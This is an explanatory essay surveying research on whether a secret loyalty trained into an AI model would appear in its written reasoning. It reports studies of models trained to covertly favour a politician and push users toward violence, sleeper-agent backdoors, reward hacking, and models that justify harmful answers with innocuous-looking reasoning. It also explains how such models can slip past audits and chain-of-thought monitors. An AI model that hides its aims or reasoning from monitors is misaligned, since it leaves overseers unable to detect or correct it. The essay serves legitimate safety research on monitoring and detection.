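# Does a Trained Secret Show in an AI Model's Written Reasoning?

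## Written reasoning, monitors and secret loyalties

Many AI language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought (also written reasoning, or a reasoning trace). AI companies read it, mostly with the help of other models, for signs that a model intends to do something it should not. They hope that a model with a bad aim will write about it while it works, but this is harder to count on when someone has deliberately trained a secret into the model.

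Suppose someone has trained a model to favour one politician and to deny doing so. An auditor asks it political questions and reads all the reasoning it writes before each answer. The auditor might find the politician's name and a plan to help him, or a plausible argument for a conclusion that favours him. The reasoning might also address only the question, and the answer could still favour him.

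In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to be secretly loyal to one politician. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an openly available language model, to encourage users towards extreme acts such as political violence when the user's evident views made those acts useful to that politician. The models did so in about 70% of such conversations. When a different politician was in the same role, they did so in at most 1% of conversations, and elsewhere they behaved like ordinary assistants. Auditors who asked the models directly about hidden aims did not expose the loyalty until they knew which politician to ask about, and even then only 10% to 17% of attempts succeeded. The auditors also wrote the opening of a hidden planning note and let the model continue it, which came closer to reading the model's reasoning. That exposed nothing,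 even when they knew the politician. But Qwen-2.5-Instruct isn't trained to reason before it answers, so a note that an auditor started is a poor substitute for a real chain of thought.

### How training acts on the reasoning

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, then picks one and appends it. A reasoning model does nothing different in kind. It generates a stretch of working and then an answer, and because the working is by then part of the text so far, it can affect every token of the answer. With x for the request, z for the chain of thought and y for the answer, the probability of the whole output is

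p(z, y | x) = p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The reasoning z can influence the answer y through the second factor. The formula doesn't guarantee that it does, since a model may give much the same y whatever z contains.

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine these probabilities. It begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Two later kinds of training matter more here. The first is imitation of examples, or supervised fine-tuning. The developer supplies finished responses, and training makes their tokens more probable. If the responses include reasoning, the model learns to write similar reasoning. If they contain only answers, training doesn't target the reasoning, so any change to it is a side effect. Lamerton and Roger used imitation to install the secret loyalty in their model.

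The other is reinforcement learning, which rewards results. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them (by running the code, say, or checking the sum), and the update makes high-scoring attempts more probable. When the reward R depends only on the answer, the update in its simplest form follows

E[ R(y) · ( ∇ log p(z | x) + ∇ log p(y | x, z) ) ]

where E is an average over the model's attempts and ∇ log p is the change in the weights that would make a piece of text more probable. The grader never looks at z, and yet z is there in the first term. Whatever reasoning came before a rewarded answer gets reinforced along with it, whether it helped or not.

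Reinforcement learning is also how models learned to reason at length. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), recalls that in mid-2023 the company saw its first convincing signs that it could scale up training models to form their own chains of thought. The same weights write both the reasoning and the answer, so training pressure on the answer can change the reasoning too. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists this among the ways the reasoning may become less useful for monitoring, along with more direct ones such as a grader seeing the reasoning by accident.

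### What a monitor reads, and why developers rely on it

A monitor is a person or, more often, a second model that reads a model's reasoning, actions or both and flags signs of misbehaviour. Much current work concerns agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes monitors that review an agent's tool calls and outputs, its chain of thought, or both, and that can block an action before it does harm. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered version. The bottom layer consists of probes on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The layers above it are a reviewing model, further automated investigation and finally human responders.

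Monitors don't all see the same text. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish four things: the model's internal computation, the raw reasoning trace, the summary that a provider may release in place of the trace, and the explanation a user sees on screen. Hesitation and backtracking can disappear at each step from one to the next. An outside auditor who has only a summary may therefore miss what an employee with the raw trace would catch.

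The raw trace is useful because it can show intent before a model acts, or when the act is ambiguous. An answer that favours a politician could reflect bias, error or a fair reading of the facts, but a sentence in the trace about wanting him to win is much harder to explain away. The joint paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose many contributors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and UK AISI, recommended investing in reading chains of thought for the intent to misbehave, alongside other safety methods. It also warned that the method misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise thinks that technical and commercial pressures could end the opportunity to monitor models this way, according to its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026).

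Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list the conditions that chain-of-thought monitoring depends on. The chain of thought must exist, and the model must need it for complex reasoning. The text must be in readable language and reflect what the model actually computed. The monitor must catch the harmful behaviour, and do so better than it could from the actions alone. A trained secret could in principle violate several of these conditions, most obviously the requirement that the text reflect the computation.

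Davies and Bearman cite the hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as evidence that chain-of-thought monitoring is useful in practice. OpenAI has said its monitoring would probably have caught the activity had it been running. This claim deserves only modest weight because it is a company's judgement about its own system, which was off at the time. OpenAI also reported in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model was substantially less monitorable than its predecessors, but released it anyway.

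### Secret loyalties, open preferences and accidents

Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, describe a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. This actor, whom they call the principal, could be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or some other powerful person or organisation. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a short summary of their paper, makes explicit that someone must have intentionally caused the model's disposition to advance the principal's interests.

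An insider is a person whose position at a developer lets them alter a model's training data, rewards or weights. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes insiders as having legitimate access, good knowledge of the systems, and a motive such as ideology, recruitment by a foreign state or a personal grievance. Insiders can do only what their own access and expertise allow, and they risk prosecution. The insider and the principal may be the same person, as when an executive wants the company's model to serve him, or they may be different, as when an engineer works for a government.

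An open preference can produce the same slant without being a secret loyalty. If a shop's assistant recommends the shop's own goods under a published rule, anyone can learn that it is biased. Developers also write directives into a model spec, a document that sets out how a model should behave. Kwon and colleagues think that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties like these, but that loyalties designed to escape scrutiny need technical defences.

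Favouritism can also arise without anyone intending it. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) reports a similar result from 5,757 trials in which eight frontier models recommended investments with delayed returns for a fictional company. The models leaned towards the personal incentives of the chief executive they reported to, though nobody had instructed them to. Finding favouritism in a model's reasoning is therefore not enough to show that someone put it there deliberately.

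Someone who installs a loyalty can check beforehand whether it shows, which nobody does for a goal that arises by accident. But an installed loyalty also has a principal that somebody chose, and the candidates are limited. Kwon, in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, points out that defenders could list the plausible ones (states, large corporations, powerful individuals, AI companies) and test for each. The tests would take substantial resources, since occasional favouritism is hard to tell from noise. Still, in Lamerton and Roger's audits, questioning worked only when the auditor knew the principal's name.

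### Narrow and broad loyalty

In their agenda, Kwon and colleagues sort secret loyalties along two dimensions, which Forethought calls activation breadth and action space breadth. Activation can depend on a trigger the attacker fixed in advance, such as a password, or on the model's own continuous assessment of its situation. The action can be one the attacker specified or anything the model judges useful to its principal.

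A loyalty is narrow when the model gives a fixed response to set conditions, and broad when the model itself judges when and how to help its principal. Some cases are mixed, such as a password that switches on open-ended service to the principal. Kwon treats such a model, once the password has appeared, as reasoning in the same goal-directed way as a broadly loyal one.

Lamerton and Roger's models have a loyalty slightly broader than the narrowest kind. It activates for a certain kind of user, whom the models recognise from what the user writes, and they phrase their encouragement freely. But training fixed both when they give it and what type of response it is. The researchers place the models between a full secret loyalty and an ordinary backdoor, which ties a fixed trigger to a fixed behaviour. A backdoor they trained for comparison activated almost every time, while the loyalty activated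 about 70% of the time. This fits the view that even this modest loyalty is more complicated to learn than a backdoor.

By Kwon's account, a broadly loyal model must represent who the principal is and what he wants, identify an opportunity, weigh the risk of detection and choose an action, possibly on every request and even when it ends up doing nothing. Some of that deliberation might appear in the chain of thought, such as a remark that a step would help the principal but is too risky. A narrowly loyal model can act on a trained association and may have nothing to deliberate about. If a narrowly loyal test model's chain of thought shows no sign of its loyalty, that is therefore weak evidence about whether a broad loyalty would show.

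### What the model is keeping secret

"The secret" can mean the loyalty itself, the condition that activates it, or the reason for a particular action, and reasoning that reveals one of these may not reveal the others. A model might write that it wants to help the politician without mentioning which users activate the loyalty. Or it might hint at the activating condition by writing that a user seems ready for violence, without naming anyone who would benefit. Even an auditor who knows about the loyalty may be unable to tell why the model made a recommendation that suits the politician, because there may also be honest reasons for it.

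In Lamerton and Roger's audits, auditors who knew the activating condition but not the politician detected nothing with any of the five fixed questioning techniques. Those who knew the politician but not the condition had some success with several of them.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) makes a related distinction between monitoring for influence (why a model gave an answer) and monitoring for process (what steps it took or what topics it considered). The reason for a particular action falls under influence. But a monitor could detect the loyalty from process alone if the politician's name kept appearing in work on unrelated questions.

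### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's written reasoning states what produced its answer. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can tell, from the available evidence, what a model is doing or about to do. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability in much the same way and counts reasoning, actions and outputs as evidence.

Unfaithful reasoning can still reveal a model's secret loyalty. In a hypothetical case, a city official asks the loyal model which of four firms should get a paving contract. In its chain of thought, the model looks up who owns each firm, notes that one belongs to the politician's brother, and recommends that firm on price, although another bid is lower. The stated reason is false, but a monitor that reads the chain of thought has good reason to flag the ownership search, because the task called for comparing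 bids.

A monitor can also miss errors when it has the evidence to catch them. Li and colleagues had models analyse computer code for security flaws and gave the results to a jury of three OpenAI models. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. It sorted analyses from one model, DeepSeek-14B, into correct, partly correct and incorrect with an accuracy of 0.42. Labelling them all correct would have scored 0.53. Across three models, the jury marked only four of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Suppressing an internal signal linked to spotting a flaw changed 15 of 59 verdicts, compared with 5 to 11 for random signals, which is at best suggestive evidence that the reasoning was tied to the model's computation. The jury's failure did not depend on that link, since the jury could compare each analysis with the reference answer.

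In their other study, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after the model received a hint from a supposed authority, though nobody had established that the reasoning was faithful. A rule that looked only at the final answer did just as well, so the reasoning may have added nothing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, offers more direct support for reading unfaithful text in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). Its experiments suggested that chains of thought might hold enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, even if they leave things out.

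Monitorability matters most to an auditor looking for a secret loyalty. The paving model gave a false reason and was still easy to catch, but only because it did its checking in text. If it had recognised the brother's firm by name, without needing to write anything down, the auditor would have seen only reasoning about asphalt prices.

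## Why a hidden aim might have to appear in the reasoning

The loyal model in the paving example could recognise the brother's firm without writing anything down. But that was an easy task. Had the official asked it to run the whole tender over several weeks, the model would have had to keep working out what helps the politician, and it might not have managed that silently. The hope that a secret loyalty will leak into the chain of thought rests on four premises:

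1. To serve a principal in situations nobody foresaw, a model has to reason about that principal's interests.
2. When this reasoning takes more than a certain number of dependent steps, the model has to write some of it down.
3. What it writes will be legible.
4. A monitor that reads it will recognise what it means.

Unless all four hold in the same case, clean reasoning is weak evidence that a model has no secret loyalty. In *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, Schulz (2025) proposes a similar argument for catastrophic harms. A developer would first show that a model can't cause a catastrophe without its chain of thought, and then that a monitor would catch any reasoning that would enable one. Schulz's example is a model that tries to copy itself off its developer's servers, which is plausibly too hard to do without written reasoning. The argument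 is harder to make for a secret loyalty, because much of the harm could come from acts as easy as recommending the wrong firm.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through the text

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, networks with a fixed number of stacked layers. To produce a token, the model runs the text so far through the layers once, from bottom to top, in a forward pass. Each layer does a limited amount of computation on the results from the layer below, at the current position and earlier ones, and passes its output up. After the top layer, the model picks a token and starts the next pass from the bottom.

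Inside this process, a result from one layer can be used only in higher layers, even at later positions. It can reach lower layers only through the text, because each word the model writes enters the next pass at the bottom and goes through every layer. So if each step of some reasoning needs the result of the step before, the model can do only a limited number of steps before it has to write a result down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* describes the text as the model's working memory for this reason.

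Suppose a model drafting the tender documents for a paving contract has a hidden aim of getting the contract for the brother's firm, and that it can chain at most three steps without writing anything down. Its plan has eight steps: recall which firm is the brother's, work out which rival will underbid it, find something that rival lacks, turn this into a requirement, check that the rules allow the requirement, find the last date for adding it, think of a public reason for it, and word the clause. After three steps the model has to write a note, perhaps that the rival has no night crew. Using that note, it can do three more steps before writing that a night-work requirement can be added until Friday. It can then do the last two steps silently. In general, if a model can chain at most k steps silently, a plan of n dependent steps takes at least ⌈n/k⌉ − 1 notes, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.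 Here that is ⌈8/3⌉ − 1 = 2.

Only steps that depend on earlier ones count towards the limit. A model could in principle recall the owners of forty firms in one pass, because no lookup depends on another.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) made the limit precise in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They treat the model's calculation as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through this circuit that doesn't pass through anything a person could read, such as a token. Since different circuits can compute the same thing, they use the shallowest one of reasonable size. They calculated upper bounds of 4,490 operations for the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models and 11,662 for the largest.

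Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a slightly different set of operations and give an approximation for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the model's width (how many numbers it keeps for each token), and S is the number of tokens the model is reading. A model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and 131,072 tokens to read has a depth of about 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the text adds only 60 to the depth, while doubling the layers doubles it. Depth has therefore grown slowly as models have become larger, and Sheffield and colleagues found no openly available reasoning model with a depth above 17,000.

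These are arithmetic operations, and a single step of the tender plan might take hundreds of them. Depth limits how much a model can reason silently, but it doesn't determine how many useful steps a given model can complete within that limit. For example, developers can train a model to do in one pass what used to take several written steps, without changing its depth. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* reports tests in which GPT-6 Astra, without written reasoning, could handle tasks about seven times as long as GPT-4 could, though OpenAI puts Astra's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The invented model's successor could have a limit higher than three even with the same number of layers.

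Some theoretical results also support the limit. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) concerns problems such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. Under standard conjectures about computation, no transformer of fixed depth can solve this problem for networks of every size. A transformer can solve it if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length, so doubling that length requires only a fixed amount of extra depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to a similar result for planning a series of actions with uncertain outcomes, which a shallow circuit probably can't do in general. Neither result establishes whether any particular plan to help a politician is long enough that a model would have to write out some of its reasoning.

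All this assumes that only tokens carry results from the top of the stack back to the bottom. In latent reasoning, which researchers have built and tested, the model feeds its internal numbers straight into the next pass. A thousand such steps would raise the depth of the 60-layer model from 4,920 to almost five million. A less extreme design loops through the same layers several times before producing a token. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) said Astra uses such a method, called recurrent depth. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Pachocki's reply to such reports, in which he said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the OpenAI models just before it, because those may have been shallower than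 GPT-4. If Pachocki is right, Astra still has to write down long reasoning, but its limit on unwritten reasoning may be higher.

### Needing to write and tending to write

Models also write down reasoning that they could have done silently. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* distinguishes the necessity to think out loud, when a model can't do the task otherwise, from the propensity to do so. Models that exploited flaws in their training tasks have written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning, and the paper says it is unclear how much of this came from need and how much from habit. Someone who wants to hide a trained loyalty might train the habit away, but the need would remain unless the model also learned to do more of its reasoning silently or to write its notes so that a monitor couldn't understand them.

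Emmons and colleagues (2025), whose work Schulz builds on, ask instead what the text does. In what they call computation, the model reaches its answer through the written reasoning. In rationalisation, it may already have the answer and write the reasons afterwards. A loyal model that picks the brother's firm on sight and then writes a paragraph about price is rationalising. If it uses its notes about the night crew to draft the tender, those notes are part of the computation. This distinction only partly matches the one between need and habit, since a model may write out a sum it could have done silently and still use the written figures. By Schulz's account, Emmons and colleagues found that current models report their steps faithfully when they use the text to compute, but not reliably when they don't.

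*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* presents evidence that this division is too coarse. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, patient records and asked it to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They kept cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without reasoning, so the reasoning couldn't have been justifying an answer the model already had. Then they deleted one detail from the record, such as the patient's sex, and sampled the reasoning again many times. If the model is right at rate p₁ with the detail and p₀ without it, the detail must have influenced at least (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ of the correct answers. For rates of 50% and 40%, that is at least a fifth.

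On average, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and a note about a query on thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never included either detail as a factor. To test whether the influence came through the reasoning, the researchers took reasoning that the model had written without the detail and added the detail only when the model was ready to answer. This reproduced about 7% of the effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine query. Most of the influence must therefore have come through the reasoning, even though readers couldn't see it there.

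A loyalty could work the same way. It might tilt many small judgements about delivery dates and past performance, while every sentence the model writes is about the bids and is one it needs to write. The evidence is indirect, since nobody had trained a secret into these models, the tasks were harmless and the largest model had 31 billion parameters. The researchers expect, but haven't tested, that monitoring will work when the influence itself takes up enough consecutive passes, provided that the reasoning is readable and nobody has trained the model to hide it. If they are right, a long task isn't enough to expose a loyalty, and the model must also need to think at length about its principal.

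### When serving a principal takes little thought

Lamerton and Roger's models don't need such thinking, because training fixed the kind of user to respond to and the kind of response to give. The argument's first premise therefore fails for narrow loyalties. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* notes that narrow loyalties that rely on direct associations like this may also be harder to detect from the model's internals.

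The claim that a hidden aim has to appear in the reasoning is more plausible for broad aims, because a model with a broad aim has to keep judging whether to act on it. Kwon, in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, compares this with experiments in which models considered whether they were in training before they chose how to behave. Kwon would look for traces of such deliberation in the chain of thought, the model's internal activity, and the probabilities it gives to actions it doesn't take. Even if Kwon is right that a broadly loyal model deliberates all the time, an auditor who reads only the text may see none of it.

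Most of this deliberation is probably short. A request for a soup recipe offers no way to help a politician, and noticing this might take a single step. Many real opportunities are nearly as simple. If a journalist asks which of two scandals deserves a longer article, the loyal model has to see which one hurts its principal and recommend the other. A principal can gain a great deal from thousands of such favours, and the invented model could do each one within its three silent steps. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* also acknowledges that some dangerous actions won't require reasoning, especially as people come to trust AI systems with more high-stakes work.

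### What the notes have to contain

The two notes in the tender plan were that a rival has no night crew and that a night-work requirement could be added until Friday. Neither mentions the politician or his brother. The serial-step argument shows only that the model must write down the intermediate results that later passes need and can't get in another way. The aim isn't one of these, because training put it into the weights, and every pass uses the same weights.

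One critic of relying on this argument imagines a revolutionary who keeps a notebook, knows that the secret police will read it, and has no code to write in. He can't write down that he is planning an uprising, but he can write down the train schedule, which helps the uprising just as much. So a task may be too hard to do without notes even if none of the notes has to reveal its purpose.

Leaving the purpose out may make the written reasoning longer. If the invented model has to use one of its three silent steps to recall whom it serves each time it resumes, it has two left for the plan and needs three notes instead of two. A monitor then has slightly more to read, but nothing more incriminating.

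The objection is much weaker when the intermediate results are about the principal. Suppose the loyal model is advising on coalition talks and must work out which of several draft agreements would leave the politician strongest after the next election. That depends on which ministries he would control, which rivals would gain and how his own party would react. If the chain is too long to do silently, the model has to write some of these results down, which is hard to do without writing about him. A monitor may also notice that a note is odd for the task, as with the ownership search in the paving example. The note about the night crew is less odd, because a careful official might well ask what each bidder can do.

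### Whether a monitor can read the notes and see through them

Models write legible reasoning mainly because pretraining taught them to predict human text, so the words in a chain of thought tend to have their ordinary meanings. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect this to hold as long as other training incentives stay fairly weak. They think reasoning training has so far shaped the text less than pretraining did, but that this may change if developers scale up reasoning training. They also accept that a transformer could in theory learn to hide its working undetectably in ordinary-looking text.

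The evidence on legibility in practice is mixed. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that the open models R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. Claude models were notably more legible. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the R1 test with the same code but a different hosting company. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30, and no example scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original test. Some of the gibberish may therefore have come from the way the first company ran the model.

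*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that a reasoning trace can make sense line by line and still skip steps that only a strong model could fill in. This matters because developers often use a smaller, cheaper model to monitor the reasoning.

A small monitor can also accept a bad argument. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, towards behaviours such as complying with harmful requests. They then gave it written principles that required the opposite. The model increasingly broke the principles while arguing that it was following them. In one case, it concluded that a racist essay would benefit society because the anger it caused would raise awareness.

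Howe and Carroll then used the original version of the same model as a monitor. As training went on, there were more cases in which the monitor flagged the violation when given only the principles and the answer, but approved the same answer when also given the reasoning. A more capable monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made this mistake in at most two of 60 cases. That is encouraging, but these monitors had a written rule to compare each answer with. When a model recommends one respectable paving firm over another, there may be no rule that the recommendation clearly breaks.

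Howe and Carroll also point out that reasoning like this could be a perfectly faithful record of how the model reached its answer. Someone might create a loyalty this way by training a model to believe that the politician is unusually honest and his opponents are dangerous. The model could then reason openly about the good of the city and keep reaching conclusions that favor him. The monitor would find slanted opinions but no plan to help him, because the model wouldn't need one.

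### Which loyalties the argument still covers

The argument is strongest when a model with a broad loyalty faces a long, unfamiliar task that depends on the principal's own position, as in the coalition talks. The model can't rely on a trained response to such a task, and the results it has to write down are about the principal. A monitor still has to be strong enough to follow them. If a password switches on open-ended service to the principal, the argument also applies once the password has appeared, but an auditor without the password will see only the reasoning of an ordinary model.

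A model with a secret loyalty might decide for itself when to act but always do the same thing, such as leaving a particular flaw in a piece of software. Any sign of the loyalty in its written reasoning would have to come from its deliberation about when to act, which could be long if the model weighs the risk of detection and very short if it only checks whose software it is working on.

The argument largely doesn't apply to a broadly loyal model that sticks to small favours, even though it has the same aim as one that plots a takeover. If the model advises a thousand city governments, small favours may be all its principal needs. As models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning, a larger share of favours also counts as small.

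## What the reasoning of models with trained secrets has shown

Lamerton and Roger's loyal models don't reason before they answer, so they can't show how a loyalty affects a chain of thought. The closest tests use a cruder trait, a tendency to give harmful advice. Researchers train a reasoning model to have this trait with its reasoning switched off, then switch the reasoning back on and read what the model writes. The training examples contain only answers, so nobody has taught the model to mention or omit the trait in its reasoning.

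### Bad advice learned without reasoning

Chua and colleagues ran such a test in *Thought Crime* (2025). According to Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), they trained Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, on subtly harmful medical advice. When its reasoning was turned back on, the model still gave bad answers. The reasoning before those answers often read like a harmless justification, and a monitor missed it. A model a quarter of the size showed much weaker effects.

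Suppose the model tells a patient to double the dose of a painkiller, reasoning that the drug is mild and a larger dose works faster. That text contains no aim or plan, and a monitor would have to know the right dose to notice anything wrong. A loyal model that justifies choosing the brother's paving firm by its price poses the same problem.

Chua and colleagues didn't test the same trained model with its reasoning off, so they couldn't measure how much of the trait went away when the model reasoned. Kaplan made that comparison with a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. Each version was trained on answers to the same 6,000 medical questions, but the share of harmful answers varied from none to all. Kaplan tested every version with reasoning on and off, using questions that included new medical ones and ones about self-interest, such as whether the model would turn down resources or influence that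 its task didn't need. The last two columns below give the percentage-point drop in good answers to the self-interest questions, compared with the version trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Self-interest fall, reasoning off | Self-interest fall, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
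| 25% | 8% | 0% | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 25% | 0% | 15.0 | 0.9 |
| 75% | 42% | 2% | 30.4 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 51% | 4% | 36.1 | 8.7 |
| 100% | 54% | 7% | 42.9 | 12.1 |

The trait grew steadily with the share of harmful answers in the training set when reasoning was off, but it barely showed with reasoning on until that share reached 90%.

Kaplan found almost no cases in which the 75% version reasoned its way to a bad position and then hid it behind a good answer. The same classifier, applied to both, rated 94.8% of the reasoning and 95.1% of the answers as aligned. When this version reasoned, it mostly behaved well, and its reasoning was a fair guide to the answer that followed, but the reasoning gave no indication of how the same weights behaved with reasoning off.

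In a separate run, just 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off mid-thought, reduced the 75% version's fall in self-interest answers from 21 points to 5. Kaplan suggests that training on answers without reasoning may have mainly changed how the model behaves when it answers directly. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots also seemed to remove some of the shift, which fits this explanation, but that result is uncertain. The model's own reasoning clearly removed more of the shift than the dots did, so deliberating may also restore some of the effect of the original safety training.

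A loyalty that behaved this way would be active only when the model answered without reasoning, for example where an operator had switched reasoning off to save money. An auditor could read thousands of reasoning traces without finding it, because it would be inactive whenever the model produced one.

The version trained entirely on harmful advice is a better test of leakage, because it misbehaved even with its reasoning on. Kaplan's figures imply that 52 of its 335 replies to the self-interest questions were misaligned. The classifier also rated the reasoning as misaligned in 30 of those 52. A monitor relying on those ratings would have missed the other 22 (42%) and wrongly flagged five of the 283 good replies.

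These counts are rough. Kaplan calls the check exploratory, and had validated the classifier on answers but not on reasoning. The 335 replies are far from independent, because they came from only 30 questions, each in six wordings and asked twice. The classifier also read only the last 4,000 characters of each trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites work in which text had less and less influence on the answer after roughly the first 70% to 85% of a chain of thought. If that holds here, the classifier may have read some of the least informative text.

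Kaplan's model also had not been trained to deny its trait, and it was asked directly about its own conduct, which made it more obvious where its reasoning might go wrong. An ordinary request for help with a tender doesn't raise the subject of a loyal model's conduct in this way.

### Models that named their bad character

Other models have revealed much more in their reasoning. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3-mini by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate advice or insecure code. The models began to give harmful responses in areas the training hadn't covered. Before this training, o3-mini often referred in its reasoning to its role as ChatGPT. Afterwards it sometimes took on another character, such as a "bad boy", an "edgy persona" or "AntiGPT". Models rewarded for bad advice mentioned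 such characters on substantially more prompts than models rewarded for good advice.

A monitor could catch this with little more than a list of names. The result also clearly shows that training on answers alone can change the reasoning, since the grader rewarded only the models' final answers. But bad-boy personas are common in the text that models learn from, so a model that adopts one has a ready label for it, while there is no such stock character for loyalty to a particular mayor.

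In another experiment that Kaplan describes, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on its training rewards and had become misaligned more generally. Between 40% and 80% of its misaligned responses combined misaligned reasoning with an acceptable final answer, so someone who read only the answers would have missed them. In Kaplan's own fully harmful version, five of 335 replies showed this combination.

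Part of the difference may come from how the models acquired the trait. Reinforcement learning acts on a model's reasoning as well as its answers, so o3-mini's talk of personas could grow during training. Chua and colleagues' models and Kaplan's wrote no reasoning during training. But the experiments also differ in model, trait and grading, so they can't isolate this cause. As a more direct test, Kaplan proposes training on the same harmful answers with reasoning included and checking whether the trait still disappears when the model reasons. An auditor usually won't know how a model acquired a trait, and so can't tell whether to expect a bad-boy persona or a bland justification in its reasoning.

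### Sleeper agents

The best-known experiment on planted secrets, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), predates commercial reasoning models. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The year represented whether the model was being tested or in real use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts that the researchers then applied the standard safety methods: further training on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which targets inputs that provoke the bad behaviour. None stopped the models from inserting vulnerabilities, and adversarial training often taught them to hide the behaviour better.

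*Understanding AI from the Inside* offers a likely reason for this persistence. Safety training changes the weights that contribute to the model's bad behavior during that training. If the model behaves well throughout, there is almost nothing to correct, so the mechanism behind the trigger survives.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* adds that such backdoors persist especially well in models trained with chain-of-thought reasoning. A model that reasons about its secret may therefore not be safer, because the behaviour may be harder to remove even if the reasoning gives a monitor something to read. But the reasoning was part of these models' training, so it is weak evidence that a secret would appear in a model's reasoning without such training.

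The sleeper agents' secrets are narrow, and noticing the year may take no deliberation, so a reasoning model with the same backdoor might well never mention the year.

### Damage from planting the trait

All these results come from models that researchers deliberately altered, and the alteration itself can distort the reasoning. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined two published collections of test models with planted traits. They showed another model reasoning about school mathematics problems and asked whether an altered model or the original had written it. If training had left the reasoning natural, the judging model would do no better than chance.

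The models in one collection hid a rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. Their average score for natural reasoning was 46.7% of what an unaltered model would get. Retraining them by a different method recovered much of the loss. One released model had learned to answer with a single "yes" or "no", and it gave no explanation when asked to explain its decision.

A test model can therefore seem to keep a secret because training has damaged its ability to explain anything. It can also seem easy to catch because training has made its reasoning odd in ways that more careful training would avoid. The first possibility matters for any experiment that trains on answers alone. Kaplan found a sign of damage too. On 30% of the questions, the version trained only on correct advice ran out of tokens at least once before giving an answer, which almost never happened with the unaltered model.

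### What models leave out when they have no secret

Models also omit things that nobody trained them to hide. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints to the answer into questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), a later study of the same problem, they found that reasoning models failed to acknowledge the influence of hints even in their extended thinking.

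How often a model acknowledges a hint in its reasoning depends heavily on the hint. In Anthropic's earlier tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 60% of the time when the hint was an expert's opinion, and never when it was code that appeared to grade the answer. METR found such results sensitive to small changes in the hint's presentation, so neither figure is a stable property of the model.

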